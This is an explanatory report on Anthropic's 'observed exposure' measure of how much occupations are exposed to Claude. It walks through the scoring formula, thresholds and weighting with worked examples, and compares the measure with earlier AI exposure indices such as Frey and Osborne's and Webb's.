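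The other reason is that programming is such a common use of Claude. In November, computing tasks accounted for about a third of app conversations and nearly half of API traffic. Fixing software errors alone made up 6% of app use and a tenth of API records. So reliable ratings for a fairly small number of programming tasks can produce much of the overlap, even if ratings for other work are less reliable.

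Massenkoff and McCrory's text gives the overlap as 97% of "the tasks observed" in the four reports, but the chart on Anthropic's page shows shares of usage, which can differ from shares of tasks. If Claude had 1,000 conversations covering 100 tasks, and 20 of those tasks had a β of 0 but accounted for only 30 conversations in total, then 97% of usage would fall on feasible tasks, but only 80% of the tasks observed would be feasible.

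The gap could be large because usage is so uneven. In August 2025, the least-used 80% of task categories accounted for 12.7% of app usage. In the chart, tasks with a β of 0 account for 3% of usage, leaving the 97%, so "97% of usage" is the safer wording. Neither wording means that people already use Claude for 97% of the tasks it could speed up, because the calculation leaves out feasible tasks that never appear in Claude's traffic, such as authorising drug refills.

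## Combining the two into a score for each occupation

Massenkoff and McCrory combine the capability ratings and the usage records in two steps. They give each O\*NET task a score, called task coverage, and then average the scores across an occupation's tasks, weighted by the working time each task takes. Their report describes the method in words, and the mathematics is in an appendix. The exact numbers here come from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, in which Jennifer Steele and Isabella Cruz compared seven exposure measures in July 2026. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a study of AI exposure and working conditions, cites the appendix and describes the same structure, with a usage threshold, a feasibility gate and extra weight for automated use.

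### The formula

A task's coverage is zero if its β is below 0.5, or if it accounts for fewer than 100 of the sampled records, which is 0.0025% of Claude's traffic. For every other task:

*task coverage = 0.5 + 0.5 × automated share*

The automated share is the fraction of a task's use in which people hand the work over to Claude. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. If a task passes both tests and 60% of its use is automated, it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which matches the formula. Such a task scores 0.5 if all its use is augmentative and 1 if all of it is automated. No task can score between 0 and 0.5.

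One hundred is 0.0025% of four million, the combined size of the August and November samples from the app and the API. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore seem to have pooled all four samples before applying the threshold.

The score of an occupation is a weighted average of its tasks:

*observed exposure = the sum, over all tasks, of (share of working time × task coverage)*

The time shares add up to 1. Scores for broad categories weight occupations by employment, so one large occupation with a low score can lower the score of a category that also contains several highly exposed occupations.

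Each covered task scores between 0.5 and 1, so an occupation's observed exposure is between half and all of the share of working time spent on covered tasks. The 33% for computer and mathematical occupations therefore means that covered tasks fill between 33% of working time, if they are all fully automated, and 66%, if they are all purely augmentative.

Massenkoff and McCrory list "API implementation" as well as automated use among the things that raise a job's exposure. They may count every API record as automated, or they may label API records the same way as app conversations, in which case API traffic raises the score only because more of it is automated. Their main text fits either reading, and the choice makes a moderate difference. A task that people reached only through the API, with August's 77% share of automated use, would score 0.89 under the labels and 1 if every API record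 counted as automated. A task with the 45% automated share in the November app data would score 0.73.

### A worked example

Take an invented occupation with four tasks. People use Claude a lot for tasks A, B and D, but hardly ever for C.

| Task | Share of working time | β | Claude use | Task coverage | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 60% automated | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | All augmentative | 0.5 | 0.15 |
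| C | 0.2 | 1 | Below the threshold | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | Heavy | 0 | 0 |

The occupation's observed exposure is 0.47. Its average β, weighted by the same time shares, is 0.75, and feasible tasks take up 90% of working time.

If use of task C rises just enough to cross the threshold, and all of that use is augmentative, C's coverage jumps from 0 to 0.5 and the occupation's score rises from 0.47 to 0.57. A single extra conversation in the sample could produce this increase. If use of task A grew a hundredfold with the same mix of automated and augmentative use, the score would not change. Even if A became fully automated, which would be a big change for the people in this job, the score would rise by only 0.08.

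More use can lower an occupation's score if the added use is collaborative. Suppose task A has 1,000 sampled conversations, of which 600 are automated, and workers then add another 1,000 in which they refine drafts with Claude. The automated share falls to 30%, A's coverage falls to 0.65, and the occupation's score falls from 0.47 to 0.41. If these workers used Claude for every feasible task, but always as a collaborator, the occupation would score 0.45, still slightly below where it started.

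These results make sense for a measure of displacement risk if automated use is a better guide to effects on jobs than augmentative use. They also mean that a change in an occupation's observed exposure is a poor guide to whether people in that occupation are using AI more.

### β as a gate

In this formula, β only determines whether a task can count. Task B, which would need added software, gets the same coverage as a task with the same pattern of use and a β of 1. If β were a multiplier, B's coverage would be 0.25 and the occupation would score 0.40.

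A good argument for the gate is that people who regularly bring a task like B to Claude at work have presumably found a way around the missing software, so a further discount would lower the task's score for a problem they have already solved.

The argument is weaker when people use Claude for only part of a task. If high-school teachers have Claude draft their exam questions, for example, the coverage applies to all the time in O\*NET's combined entry on exams, including the hours teachers spend supervising exams.

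The gate also excludes real use, as it does for task D. Such tasks account for 3% of Claude usage, or 120,000 of four million records, which is enough in principle to bring 1,200 tasks to the threshold of 100 records each. Usage is so concentrated that the true number of tasks must be far lower, but the 3% alone does not show that the gate has little effect on the scores.

Yin and Ogut describe observed exposure differently, as the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues weighted by each occupation's share of conversations. Under that description, β would be a multiplier and every additional conversation would affect the score. The published scores fit the gate and threshold better. Computer programmers score 75% and data entry keyers 67%, but weighting by conversation share would probably put them much further apart, because so much of Claude's traffic is programming. Steele and Cruz found that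 an occupation's share of August's queries ranged from 0 to 14%, with a median below 0.01%.

The difference matters for Yin and Ogut's argument about platform selection. If programmers are heavily overrepresented among Claude's users, their score does not rise in proportion. The overrepresentation can still affect the score by pushing rare programming tasks over the threshold and by changing the mix of automated and augmentative use.

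### The usage threshold

Far more tasks score zero because of low usage than because of the capability ratings, which rule out about 44% of the 17,998 tasks. In the August data, Steele and Cruz found no recorded Claude use for 15,229 of 17,659 tasks, or about 86%. Even if all the other 2,430 tasks were feasible, they would make up only about a quarter of the feasible tasks. The November data, and the splitting of counts between near-identical tasks, will have added some more tasks with recorded use.

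Many tasks fall near or below the line, so its position matters, and chance partly determines which tasks cross it. A task expected to appear 90 times in a sample of four million records will reach 100 by chance in about one sample in six. If that task fills a fifth of the working day, as C does, crossing the line adds at least 0.1 to the occupation's score. These errors partly cancel out in an occupation with 30 tasks of similar length, but much less in one where two or three tasks take up most of the time.

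The threshold also appears to count only work-related use, since Massenkoff and McCrory ask for "sufficient work-related usage". If so, a task with 64% work-related conversations, like requests for help developing software, needs about 160 conversations in total to reach 100, while one with 17%, like managing everyday life, needs nearly 600. Massenkoff and McCrory do not explain in their main text how they applied this rule to the August data, which had no work label.

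Fixed sample sizes make scores harder to compare over time. A count of 100 reflects a task's share of Claude's traffic, not how much people use Claude for it. If everyone used Claude twice as much for everything, the scores would stay the same. A task could even lose its coverage while its use was growing, if other uses of Claude were growing faster. Researchers can therefore detect the spread of Claude to new kinds of work much more easily than an increase in its use.

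The choice between a percentage and a fixed count also affects future versions of the measure. In a sample of eight million records, 0.0025% of traffic would be 200 conversations. If Massenkoff and McCrory kept the minimum at 100, many more tasks would meet it, and exposure would appear to rise even if nobody had changed how they work.

Mouchel and colleagues also fit their ratings to Claude usage, but they treat it as "an anchor rather than ground truth", because low usage can have causes other than the limits of AI. Observed exposure, by contrast, counts low usage as zero whatever the cause.

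### Weighting tasks by working time

The score weights each task by the time workers spend on it, so a barber's paperwork counts less than cutting hair. Nobody has measured how long American workers spend on each of roughly 18,000 tasks, so researchers have to estimate it.

Massenkoff and McCrory do not give the source of their time shares in their main text. The most likely source is the method that Appel and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, used in January 2026 for a related measure called effective AI coverage. Effective AI coverage is the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully. To weight the tasks, Appel and colleagues combined estimates of hours from earlier Anthropic research by Alex Tamkin and McCrory with O\*NET survey data on how often workers do each task. Tamkin and McCrory got their estimates by asking a language model how much time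 workers in an occupation spend on a task.

Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, object that Tamkin and McCrory checked these shares only for consistency between different wordings of the question, not against outside data. They instead calculate how often a task occurs from the O\*NET surveys and ask a language model only which of two tasks takes longer to do once. They then find durations that match this order as closely as possible and fill a seven-hour working day. Across 16,510 combinations of occupation and task, the rank correlation between their results and Tamkin and McCrory's shares was 0.55, so two reasonable ways of estimating working time agree only moderately.

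Examples from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. Eloundou and colleagues' method counts core tasks in full and supplementary tasks at half. By that count, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, mostly treatment plans, records and referrals, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that the exposed tasks take up 16% of the therapist's time. By the same count, 37% of an actuary's tasks are exposed, but these include the calculations and statistical analysis that fill an estimated 89% of the actuary's working time.

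Weighting tasks by time also replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Computer programmers entered the list and customer service representatives left it, because quick tasks such as updating a record make up a smaller share of the workday than of the task list. The 25 least exposed occupations stayed the same.

These comparisons use capability ratings, not observed exposure, so they don't show that the customer service score of about 70% is wrong. The new time shares also have weaknesses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations to rank their tasks by length. The rankings agreed reasonably well with the estimates in four occupations, but the agreement was weakest in customer service, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Still, a score that high requires the covered tasks to take up at least 70% of a representative's time, and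 the two methods may differ on estimates of this kind.

Time weighting very likely affects some occupations' scores substantially, although Massenkoff and McCrory report, according to Steele and Cruz, that their estimates are insensitive to it. Appel and colleagues found that Claude covered only two of the nine tasks of data entry keyers, including the largest, reading source documents and entering the data. With equal weights, those two tasks would give a score of at most 22%, but the published score is 67%. Most of that score comes from the time weights, unless several more tasks passed the threshold once Massenkoff and McCrory added the API data.

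Microbiologists show the opposite pattern in the same Anthropic data. Claude covers half of their tasks, but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time, so weighting by time lowers their score. Anthropic publishes the task scores separately, so other researchers can choose different weights. Yu, for example, gave every task record equal weight.

### Stable ranks and unstable percentages

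Besides the values of β, Massenkoff and McCrory list three other judgement calls: how much use counts as significant, how much more automated use should count than augmentative use, and how to treat tasks that closely resemble a heavily used task but are too rare to appear in the sample.

Massenkoff and McCrory's evidence that the ranking barely depends on these choices is an "exceedingly high" Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. Halving every score would keep every occupation in its place, so the correlation with the original scores would be 1, but the figure for computer and mathematical occupations would fall from 33% to about 17%.

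The invented occupation shows how far the choices can move a single score.

| Change to the method | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Augmentative use gets no weight | 0.24 |
| Augmentative use gets full weight | 0.70 |
| β multiplies each task's coverage | 0.40 |
| A lower threshold lets C count, with all its use augmentative | 0.57 |
| No feasibility test, and half of D's use is automated | 0.55 |
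| Every task has equal weight | 0.33 |

The weight given to augmentative use makes the largest difference to the scores here, but it may have almost no effect on the ranking. Appel and colleagues found that the share of automated use was roughly the same for tasks needing more education and tasks needing less. If that share were 60% in every occupation, a covered task would score 0.6 if augmentative use got no weight, 0.8 if it got half weight and 1 if it got full weight. Changing the weight would then raise or lower the scores of all occupations together, without changing their order.

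The weight of half is a judgement that working on a task with Claude matters half as much for jobs as handing it over, and no data on Claude use could confirm it. Half may be too much if augmentative use makes workers so productive that employers need more of them, or too little if it allows a team of four to do the work of five.

The half weight also limits how far observed exposure can rise. With the November app mix, if people used Claude for every feasible task in computer and mathematical occupations, the score would be only about 68%, compared with a theoretical capability of 94%.

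A high correlation may also come partly from the occupations with scores of zero. About 30% of workers are in jobs with no covered tasks, such as cooks and lifeguards. Changing the time weights or the weight of augmentative use leaves these jobs at zero, so they stay tied for last place. This raises the correlation even if the ranking of the exposed occupations changes. Calculating the correlation without the zeros would be a stricter test.

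Many occupations can change rank even when the correlation between two rankings is high. Yin and Ogut compared five releases of Claude app data and found rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. The first and last releases, fourteen months apart, had a correlation of 0.85, yet 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking between them, and 4.4% moved by at least two quarters. Those shifts reflect changes in usage over time, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory varied the method and kept the data the same, so their correlations may well be higher. But their unemployment analysis compares workers in the top quarter of exposure with those who have none, so the number of occupations that cross the top-quarter boundary matters more than the overall correlation.

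### How finely to divide the work

Massenkoff and McCrory did find that one choice, how broadly to group tasks, affects the results. Steele and Cruz report that occupational exposure is somewhat sensitive to this choice, and that they saw the same in their own analysis of Claude data. They compared O\*NET's individual tasks with its 41 "generalized work activities", such as thinking creatively or working with computers.

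The threshold helps to explain this. If O\*NET listed tasks A and C of the invented occupation as a single task, their combined use would be far above the threshold, so C's share of working time would also count and the occupation would score about 0.63 instead of 0.47. If A had 300 sampled conversations and O\*NET instead split it into five narrower tasks with 60 conversations each, none would reach the threshold of 100, and the score would fall to 0.15. In all three cases, the workers would be doing the same work with the same help from Claude.

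Broad groups also make occupations look more alike, because most jobs involve some creative thinking and some computer work. In their own measure, Steele and Cruz used individual tasks for Claude and the broad activities for ChatGPT, because OpenAI had published nothing more detailed. The Claude scores ranged from 5% to 62%, and the ChatGPT scores only from 27% to 40%. Some of this difference arises because they deliberately assigned the broad activities a narrower range of values.

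Splitting the counts between near-identical tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. If O\*NET words the same duty in two ways and Claude assigns 180 conversations to the pair, each version gets 90 and both score zero, though a single entry would have passed easily. O\*NET also divides some jobs much more finely than others, listing nine tasks for data entry keyers and 32 for high-school teachers. A job split into more tasks needs more Claude traffic to cover the same amount of work.

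## What the scores show and what a score means

Most occupations have little or no observed exposure. The website *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?* displays the scores Anthropic released for 756 occupations. Of these, 411 score zero and only 35 score 40% or more. The average is 7.7%, or about 17% without the zeros. Neither average is weighted by the number of people in each occupation.

### The ten most exposed occupations

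| Occupation | Observed exposure |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1% |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1% |
| Medical record specialists | 66.7% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8% |
| Sales representatives | 63% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57% |
| Software quality assurance analysts | 40–57% |
| Information security analysts | 40–57% |
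| Computer user support specialists | 40–57% |

Euronews (2026) gives the first five scores to one decimal place, while CBS News and other outlets round them. The ranges for the last three follow from their rank, which is below financial analysts but well within the 35 occupations that score at least 40%.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives the highest score as 0.73 rather than 0.745. The table's 74.5% is the better figure because it appears both in Anthropic's chart and on the website that displays the released scores. The averages agree (0.08 and 7.7%), so Steele and Cruz probably used the same data. Their highest score may be lower because they matched the data to a list of occupations that combines programmers with a less exposed group.

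"Computer programmers" also excludes software developers, which the US classification treats as a separate and much larger occupation. Interview Query's *AI Exposure Is Highest in These 10 Professions, Anthropic Research Finds* lists "software developers and programmers", but software developers are not in the top ten. Four of the top ten are computer occupations, but the computer and mathematical category as a whole averages only 33%, so the other occupations in it must average less than that.

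Sales occupations come closest to their theoretical limit, with an observed exposure of 27% and a theoretical capability of 62%. Euronews divides the first figure by the second and concludes that 43% of the potential is already in use. That share is a minimum, because the measure gives augmentative use half weight. If all the use were augmentative, covered tasks would fill 54% of working time, or 87% of the time spent on feasible tasks.

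Architecture and engineering are at the other extreme, with a theoretical capability of 85% but observed exposure of only about 5% of that, or roughly 4% of working time. Much of this work may depend on added software that the 2023 raters only had to imagine.

### Occupations with a score of zero

Occupations that score zero make up 54% of all occupations but employ only about 30% of workers, so they tend to be small. They include cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and dressing room attendants. Massenkoff and McCrory say these occupations score zero because their tasks appeared too rarely in Claude's traffic. Dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics would score zero however much people used Claude, because the capability ratings rule out all their tasks.

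An occupation can score zero even if Claude has done some of its tasks. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people had used Claude at some point for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of jobs, but only 46% of occupations have an observed exposure above zero. If the two lists of occupations are comparable, some occupations that score zero must have had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the data, but those tasks appeared too rarely to count or were rated infeasible.

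A score of zero does not mean that a job is safe from automation, since the measure covers only language models. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) introduced a separate index for robots, in which driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed. The paper estimates that robots or language models could do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time. However, robots can compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3% of tasks.

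### Who works in the most and least exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers in the top quarter of exposure with those with zero exposure, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They used data from August to October 2022, the three months before ChatGPT's release, to see who held these jobs before AI chatbots could have changed the workforce.

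Compared with workers with zero exposure, the most exposed workers were older, earned 47% more on average, and were 16 percentage points more likely to be women. The share of white workers was 11 percentage points higher, and the share of Asian workers was nearly double. Graduate degrees were held by 17.4% of the most exposed group and 4.5% of the zero-exposure group.

Earlier computers mainly automated middle-income factory and clerical work. Some clerical jobs still rank near the top of the new list, but so do well-paid analysts. The link between exposure and higher pay isn't unique to Claude's data. Steele and Cruz also found that exposure rises with salary in the models published since 2020 that they compared. The workers most exposed to robots, by contrast, are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid.

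### What 75% means

The score of 74.5% for computer programmers is the average coverage of their tasks, weighted by working time. Different situations could produce this score. If all use of the covered tasks were automated, those tasks would fill 74.5% of a programmer's time, and the remaining tasks would be infeasible or rare in Claude's traffic. If the covered tasks filled the whole working day, only about 49% of their use would be automated, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.49 is 0.745. The true figures probably lie between these two cases.

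**The score does not measure the share of programmers' work that AI does.** A task needs only 100 records in the samples to count. Suppose programmers perform a task a million times in the sampled weeks and use Claude for it 100 of those times. The task gets full coverage, although Claude did 0.01% of the work. Steele and Cruz interpret task coverage as the fraction of a feasible task that Claude was handling in late 2025, but the formula does not include how often people did the task without Claude. It also counts failed attempts as much as successful ones.

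The score for programmers does not measure the share of them who use AI. In principle, a task's 100 records could come from as few as five accounts, none of them a programmer's. To find out how many programmers use AI, researchers have to ask them, as Bick and colleagues do in their survey.

A programmer's score is not the probability that they will lose their job. Outlook Business' *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* made this mistake when it reported that Anthropic had found the "observed probability of a job being replaced by AI" to be much lower than the theoretical estimates. Anthropic had compared two measures of task coverage. A probability of job loss would need a period, such as the next five years, and evidence about how often workers at a given level of exposure lose their jobs, and the formula includes neither.

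Anthropic's own shorthand can also mislead. In June 2026 the company described observed exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks "we already see being done with Claude". This description leaves out both the weighting by time and the half weight for augmentative use.

The same report compared the scores with what users say about their jobs. Anthropic surveyed Claude users from April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to usage data. It asked users to choose one of five bands for the share of their work tasks that AI could do entirely on its own. Users in occupations with higher observed exposure tended to choose higher bands, which gives the ranking some support, but the answers were consistently higher than the scores.

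Anthropic suggests this is because not everyone does every task in their occupation, and because the survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot. The question was also about what AI could do, whereas the scores depend on what people have used Claude for, so some difference is to be expected. Users in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase over the next year as everyone else, so a high score is a poor guide to where users expect AI to advance fastest.

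### Why an average can mislead about job loss

Two hypothetical occupations could both score 0.6 with different patterns of Claude use. In the first, Claude use is fully automated for tasks that fill 60% of the working day, and nobody uses Claude for the rest. In the second, people use Claude for every task, but only 20% of that use is automated. Massenkoff and McCrory cite three lines of research that give reasons to expect employment effects to differ in such cases.

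In *O-Ring Automation*, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2025) model jobs in which failure at one task spoils the whole result. Massenkoff and McCrory infer from this model that AI may affect employment only once it has reached every task in a job to some degree. The second occupation would then be more vulnerable than the first, even though most of the second's AI use is collaborative.

An essay by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains how the model works. A worker divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks, and each hour adds *a* to the quality of a task. Output is the product of all the qualities:

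*output before automation = (ah/n)ⁿ*

If a firm automates *k* tasks at quality *θ*, the worker can divide the same hours among the remaining tasks:

*output after automation = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

With four tasks, eight hours and *a* = 1, each task gets two hours and has a quality of 2, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software takes over two tasks at the same quality, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Even if the software did its two tasks at half that quality, output would still be 16. Automating half of this job can therefore make the worker more valuable.

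Whether the firm then needs more or fewer workers depends on demand. Each worker in the example now produces four times as much. If lower prices lead customers to buy eight times as much, the firm needs twice as many workers, but if they buy only twice as much, it needs half as many. Under this model, an occupation can therefore lose jobs even when AI does only some of its tasks.

The essay adds that employers have more reason to automate a job with few tasks. Spending $10 million to automate the last task that needs a person saves the whole salary, while the same investment achieves much less if 19 other tasks still need someone. A management consultant who uses AI for research, data analysis and slides would have a higher exposure score than a truck driver, but by this argument the truck driver may be at greater risk because the job consists mostly of driving.

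A reader commenting on the essay points out that such jobs could change abruptly, with workers becoming more valuable until a firm automates the last task. Observed exposure could then rise for years without any job losses, and it would be hard to tell from the scores when losses would begin. No occupation seems to have reached that point. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, McCrory wrote in July 2026 that no job in O\*NET has all its tasks handled by Claude.

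Menaka Hampole and colleagues (2025) found that demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks rises, but falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the others. For example, software that files expense reports gives an office worker more time for other tasks. A chatbot that affects every part of a customer service job leaves the worker with fewer tasks to shift to.

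This too suggests that the first invented occupation, with 40% of its time untouched, has better prospects than the second. Unlike in the O-ring argument, average exposure still matters here, since a higher average lowers demand when concentration is the same. But the evidence covers 2010 to 2023, so it mostly concerns older kinds of AI. Language models may affect a wider range of tasks at once, which would leave workers less room to adjust.

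David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) argue that the effect of automation depends on whether it removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job. In Steele and Cruz's summary, automating expert tasks opens the occupation to more people but lowers its wages, while automating inexpert tasks raises wages but reduces employment.

AI could raise or lower the expertise needed for customer service. If software answers the simple questions, the remaining staff handle difficult disputes, and fewer people are qualified for the job. If it guides staff through the disputes, people with less experience can do the work. Steele and Cruz cite a study of 5,000 call-centre workers in which AI-generated suggestions increased the number of problems resolved per hour by 14%, with larger gains for less skilled workers. Observed exposure could be the same in both cases, because the formula doesn't account for expertise.

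Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge the problem and ask whether anyone should expect employment to change at just 10% coverage. They use the average for simplicity and because they are mainly looking for large effects, which they assume will reach the most exposed workers first. Using the average is a reasonable starting point for tracking the whole labour market, but a weak basis for telling one person whether to train as a programmer. Researchers can test the other theories by using the released task scores to calculate how many of an occupation's tasks have no coverage, or how concentrated its coverage is.

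### Whether Anthropic has updated the scores

Anthropic appears not to have recalculated the scores since March 2026, so they still reflect Claude usage from August and November 2025. Its report of 24 March 2026 analysed February usage but gave no new occupation scores, and its June report referred to observed exposure as prior work. Recent publications on Anthropic's *Economics* page include the robot index but no new version of observed exposure. Poleg also uses the original file in *AI usage by occupation*, treating it as the latest usable release by occupation.

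Judging by the February data, an update could move scores in either direction. Almost all the tasks in that sample had appeared in earlier ones, but use of the Claude app had become more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of conversations, down from 24% in November, so some rarer tasks may now be common enough to count. However, the automated share of API traffic fell sharply, which would lower the coverage of tasks that already count.

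Sales representatives and financial analysts might score higher. The share of API traffic for sales outreach, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled between November and February, and so did the share for monitoring markets and proposing investments.

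## How the measure differs from earlier exposure indices

Researchers had been scoring occupations for their exposure to computers and AI for more than a decade before Massenkoff and McCrory published their measure. The indices differ mainly in the evidence they use, which may be people's judgements of what machines can do, the wording of patents, or records of what people use AI for. Steele and Cruz compared seven indices and found that they often rank the same occupations very differently.

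### What each index takes as evidence

The best known of the older indices comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, which circulated in 2013 and appeared in a journal in 2017. Frey and Osborne used O\*NET task descriptions to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model to predict the label from nine O\*NET ratings of things machines did badly, such as persuading people, caring for others and tasks requiring finger dexterity. They used the model to estimate, for each of 702 occupations, the probability that a machine could do the whole job.

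Steele and Cruz point out that Frey and Osborne's index is the only one in the comparison that treats a job as a single unit. Its score of 0.5 means that a job is as likely to be fully automatable as not, whereas an observed exposure of 0.5 means that people use Claude for tasks that fill at least half of the working day.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) asked how well different kinds of work suit machine learning. Workers on a crowdsourcing website rated O\*NET's detailed work activities on 23 criteria, including whether data are available and how much is at stake if the result is wrong. High stakes lowered the score. The scale runs from 1 to 5, but all occupations score between 2.83 and 3.91, and most are very close to the average of 3.46. Small differences in the ratings can therefore move an occupation far up or down the ranking.

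Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead of raters. He extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's tasks. A patent for diagnosing a disease, for example, would raise the score of occupations whose tasks include making diagnoses. This method favours physical machines and scientific tools, which Steele and Cruz think are easier to patent than software built around a language model.

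Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) scored abilities rather than tasks. They surveyed 2,000 people about ten fast-improving applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and asked whether each application could be used for each of 52 human abilities. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities that many of the applications could be used for. The average score is set to zero, so a score shows whether an occupation is more or less exposed than others but not how much of its work AI could do.

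Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks for exposure to language models in particular. Steele and Cruz use the Eloundou paper's separate automation score instead of β. This score is GPT-4's estimate of how much of a task a language model could do by itself, and it correlates with β at about 0.94 across tasks.

Handa and colleagues (2025) used records of Claude conversations instead of judgements of capability. Anthropic's summary said that AI was used in at least a quarter of tasks in about 36% of occupations, and in three quarters of tasks in about 4%. This count gives each task equal weight, however long it takes. In *Working with AI* (2025), Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft similarly matched conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to work activities. They also accounted for how often Copilot completed an activity and how much of it Copilot could handle.

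| Index | What is scored, and from what evidence | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations, from 70 hand-made labels and a statistical model | A machine could probably do the entire job |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Work activities, from crowdsourced ratings | The work suits machine learning |
| Webb | Tasks, from the titles of AI patents | Inventors are patenting AI for similar work |
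| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities, from crowdsourced ratings | The job relies on abilities for which AI is useful |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks, from ratings by people and GPT-4 | A language model could speed up or do much of the work |
| Handa and colleagues | Tasks, from Claude conversations | Many of the job's tasks appear in Claude's traffic |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Work activities, from Copilot conversations | Copilot helps with many of the job's activities |
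| Massenkoff and McCrory | Tasks, from capability ratings and Claude traffic | People use Claude for feasible tasks that fill much of the day, and often hand them over |

Observed exposure is the only index in the table that requires both a capability rating and a record of use, so a low score is harder to interpret. A low score from Eloundou and colleagues means the raters doubted the technology could help. Low observed exposure may mean the same, but may also mean people haven't started using Claude for the work or use it mainly as a collaborator.

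### How far the rankings disagree

The indices' scores aren't directly comparable, because a score of 0.3 means something different in each index. Steele and Cruz therefore put the indices on a common scale and compared them in pairs. The indices by Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Webb had very little in common with one another or with the newer indices.

The top occupations on each list show how much the measures differ. In the table, the occupations for observed exposure come from Massenkoff and McCrory. The rest come from Steele and Cruz, who use the automation score for the index by Eloundou and colleagues.

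| Index | Two of the most exposed occupations | Relationship between exposure and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Strongly negative |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Mechanical drafters, morticians | None |
| Webb | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Positive |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Strongly positive |
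| Eloundou and colleagues | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Positive |
| Observed exposure | Computer programmers, customer service representatives | Positive |

Frey and Osborne's exposure scores are higher for low-paid work, while those of Felten and colleagues are higher for high-paid work, so a student who wanted to avoid exposed occupations would draw opposite conclusions from the two indices. Two indices can also rank the same occupation highly by coincidence. Telemarketers are near the top of both Frey and Osborne's index and that of Eloundou and colleagues, although the two are otherwise uncorrelated.

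Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions about personal contact. Frey and Osborne treated social skills as an obstacle to automation, whereas Felten and colleagues place educators among the most exposed workers because teaching relies on verbal abilities. The Claude data show heavy use for teaching and advising, but people tend to work through these tasks with the model instead of handing them over. Observed exposure therefore counts this use only in part, so these jobs score lower than they would on a simple count of conversations.

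Webb's index, which uses patents, ranks engineering jobs as highly exposed to AI, but Massenkoff and McCrory find that Claude covers only about 4% of working time in architecture and engineering. Both results could be right, since inventors may be patenting AI for work that few people use a chatbot for.

In the comparison, the indices that match most closely are based on similar evidence. Felten and colleagues' scores resemble those of Eloundou and colleagues, although the first team had people rate 52 abilities and the second had GPT-4 rate some 19,000 tasks. Observed exposure correlates at 0.89 with Steele and Cruz's own measure, which they built from Claude and ChatGPT data. They assumed that AI could do 80% of a task that ranked in the top 5% for Claude use and 5% of a task with no recorded use, and they did not use the 2023 capability ratings.

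That correlation is weaker support for observed exposure than it looks. Steele and Cruz averaged a Claude score with a ChatGPT score, but the Claude scores vary about five times as much between occupations, so they largely determine the combined ranking. The result mainly shows that two different formulas give similar rankings when they use data from the same product.

The indices agree most about which jobs have low exposure. *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven measures. All seven gave plumbers minimal exposure, but they disagreed more about jobs with high exposure. Studies that compare the most exposed workers with everyone else will therefore put different people in the exposed group depending on which index they use.

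The choice of index doesn't always change the conclusion, however. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), an American research organisation, analysed employment with five exposure measures and got consistent findings. Two indices can differ on many occupations and still give similar results if they put enough of the same workers in the exposed group.

One response to the disagreement is to combine the indices. Steele and Cruz average five of them for their career advice. They exclude Frey and Osborne's index because it is an outlier, and observed exposure because it overlaps with their own measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. According to TechInformed, the agency used three theoretical indices and two based on Claude and Copilot use, and put 206 occupations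 in the highest group.

Averaging works well when several measurements of the same thing have different errors, but these indices partly measure different things. An occupation can get a middling average because, according to one index, AI could do nearly all of its work and, according to another, hardly anyone uses AI for it. Reporting those two results separately is more informative. The agency's categories also inherit a weakness of the underlying indices, which generally treat tasks as independent. As Nordqvist explains, AI can prepare a plumber's quote, but someone still has to reach the pipe, repair it and check the result.

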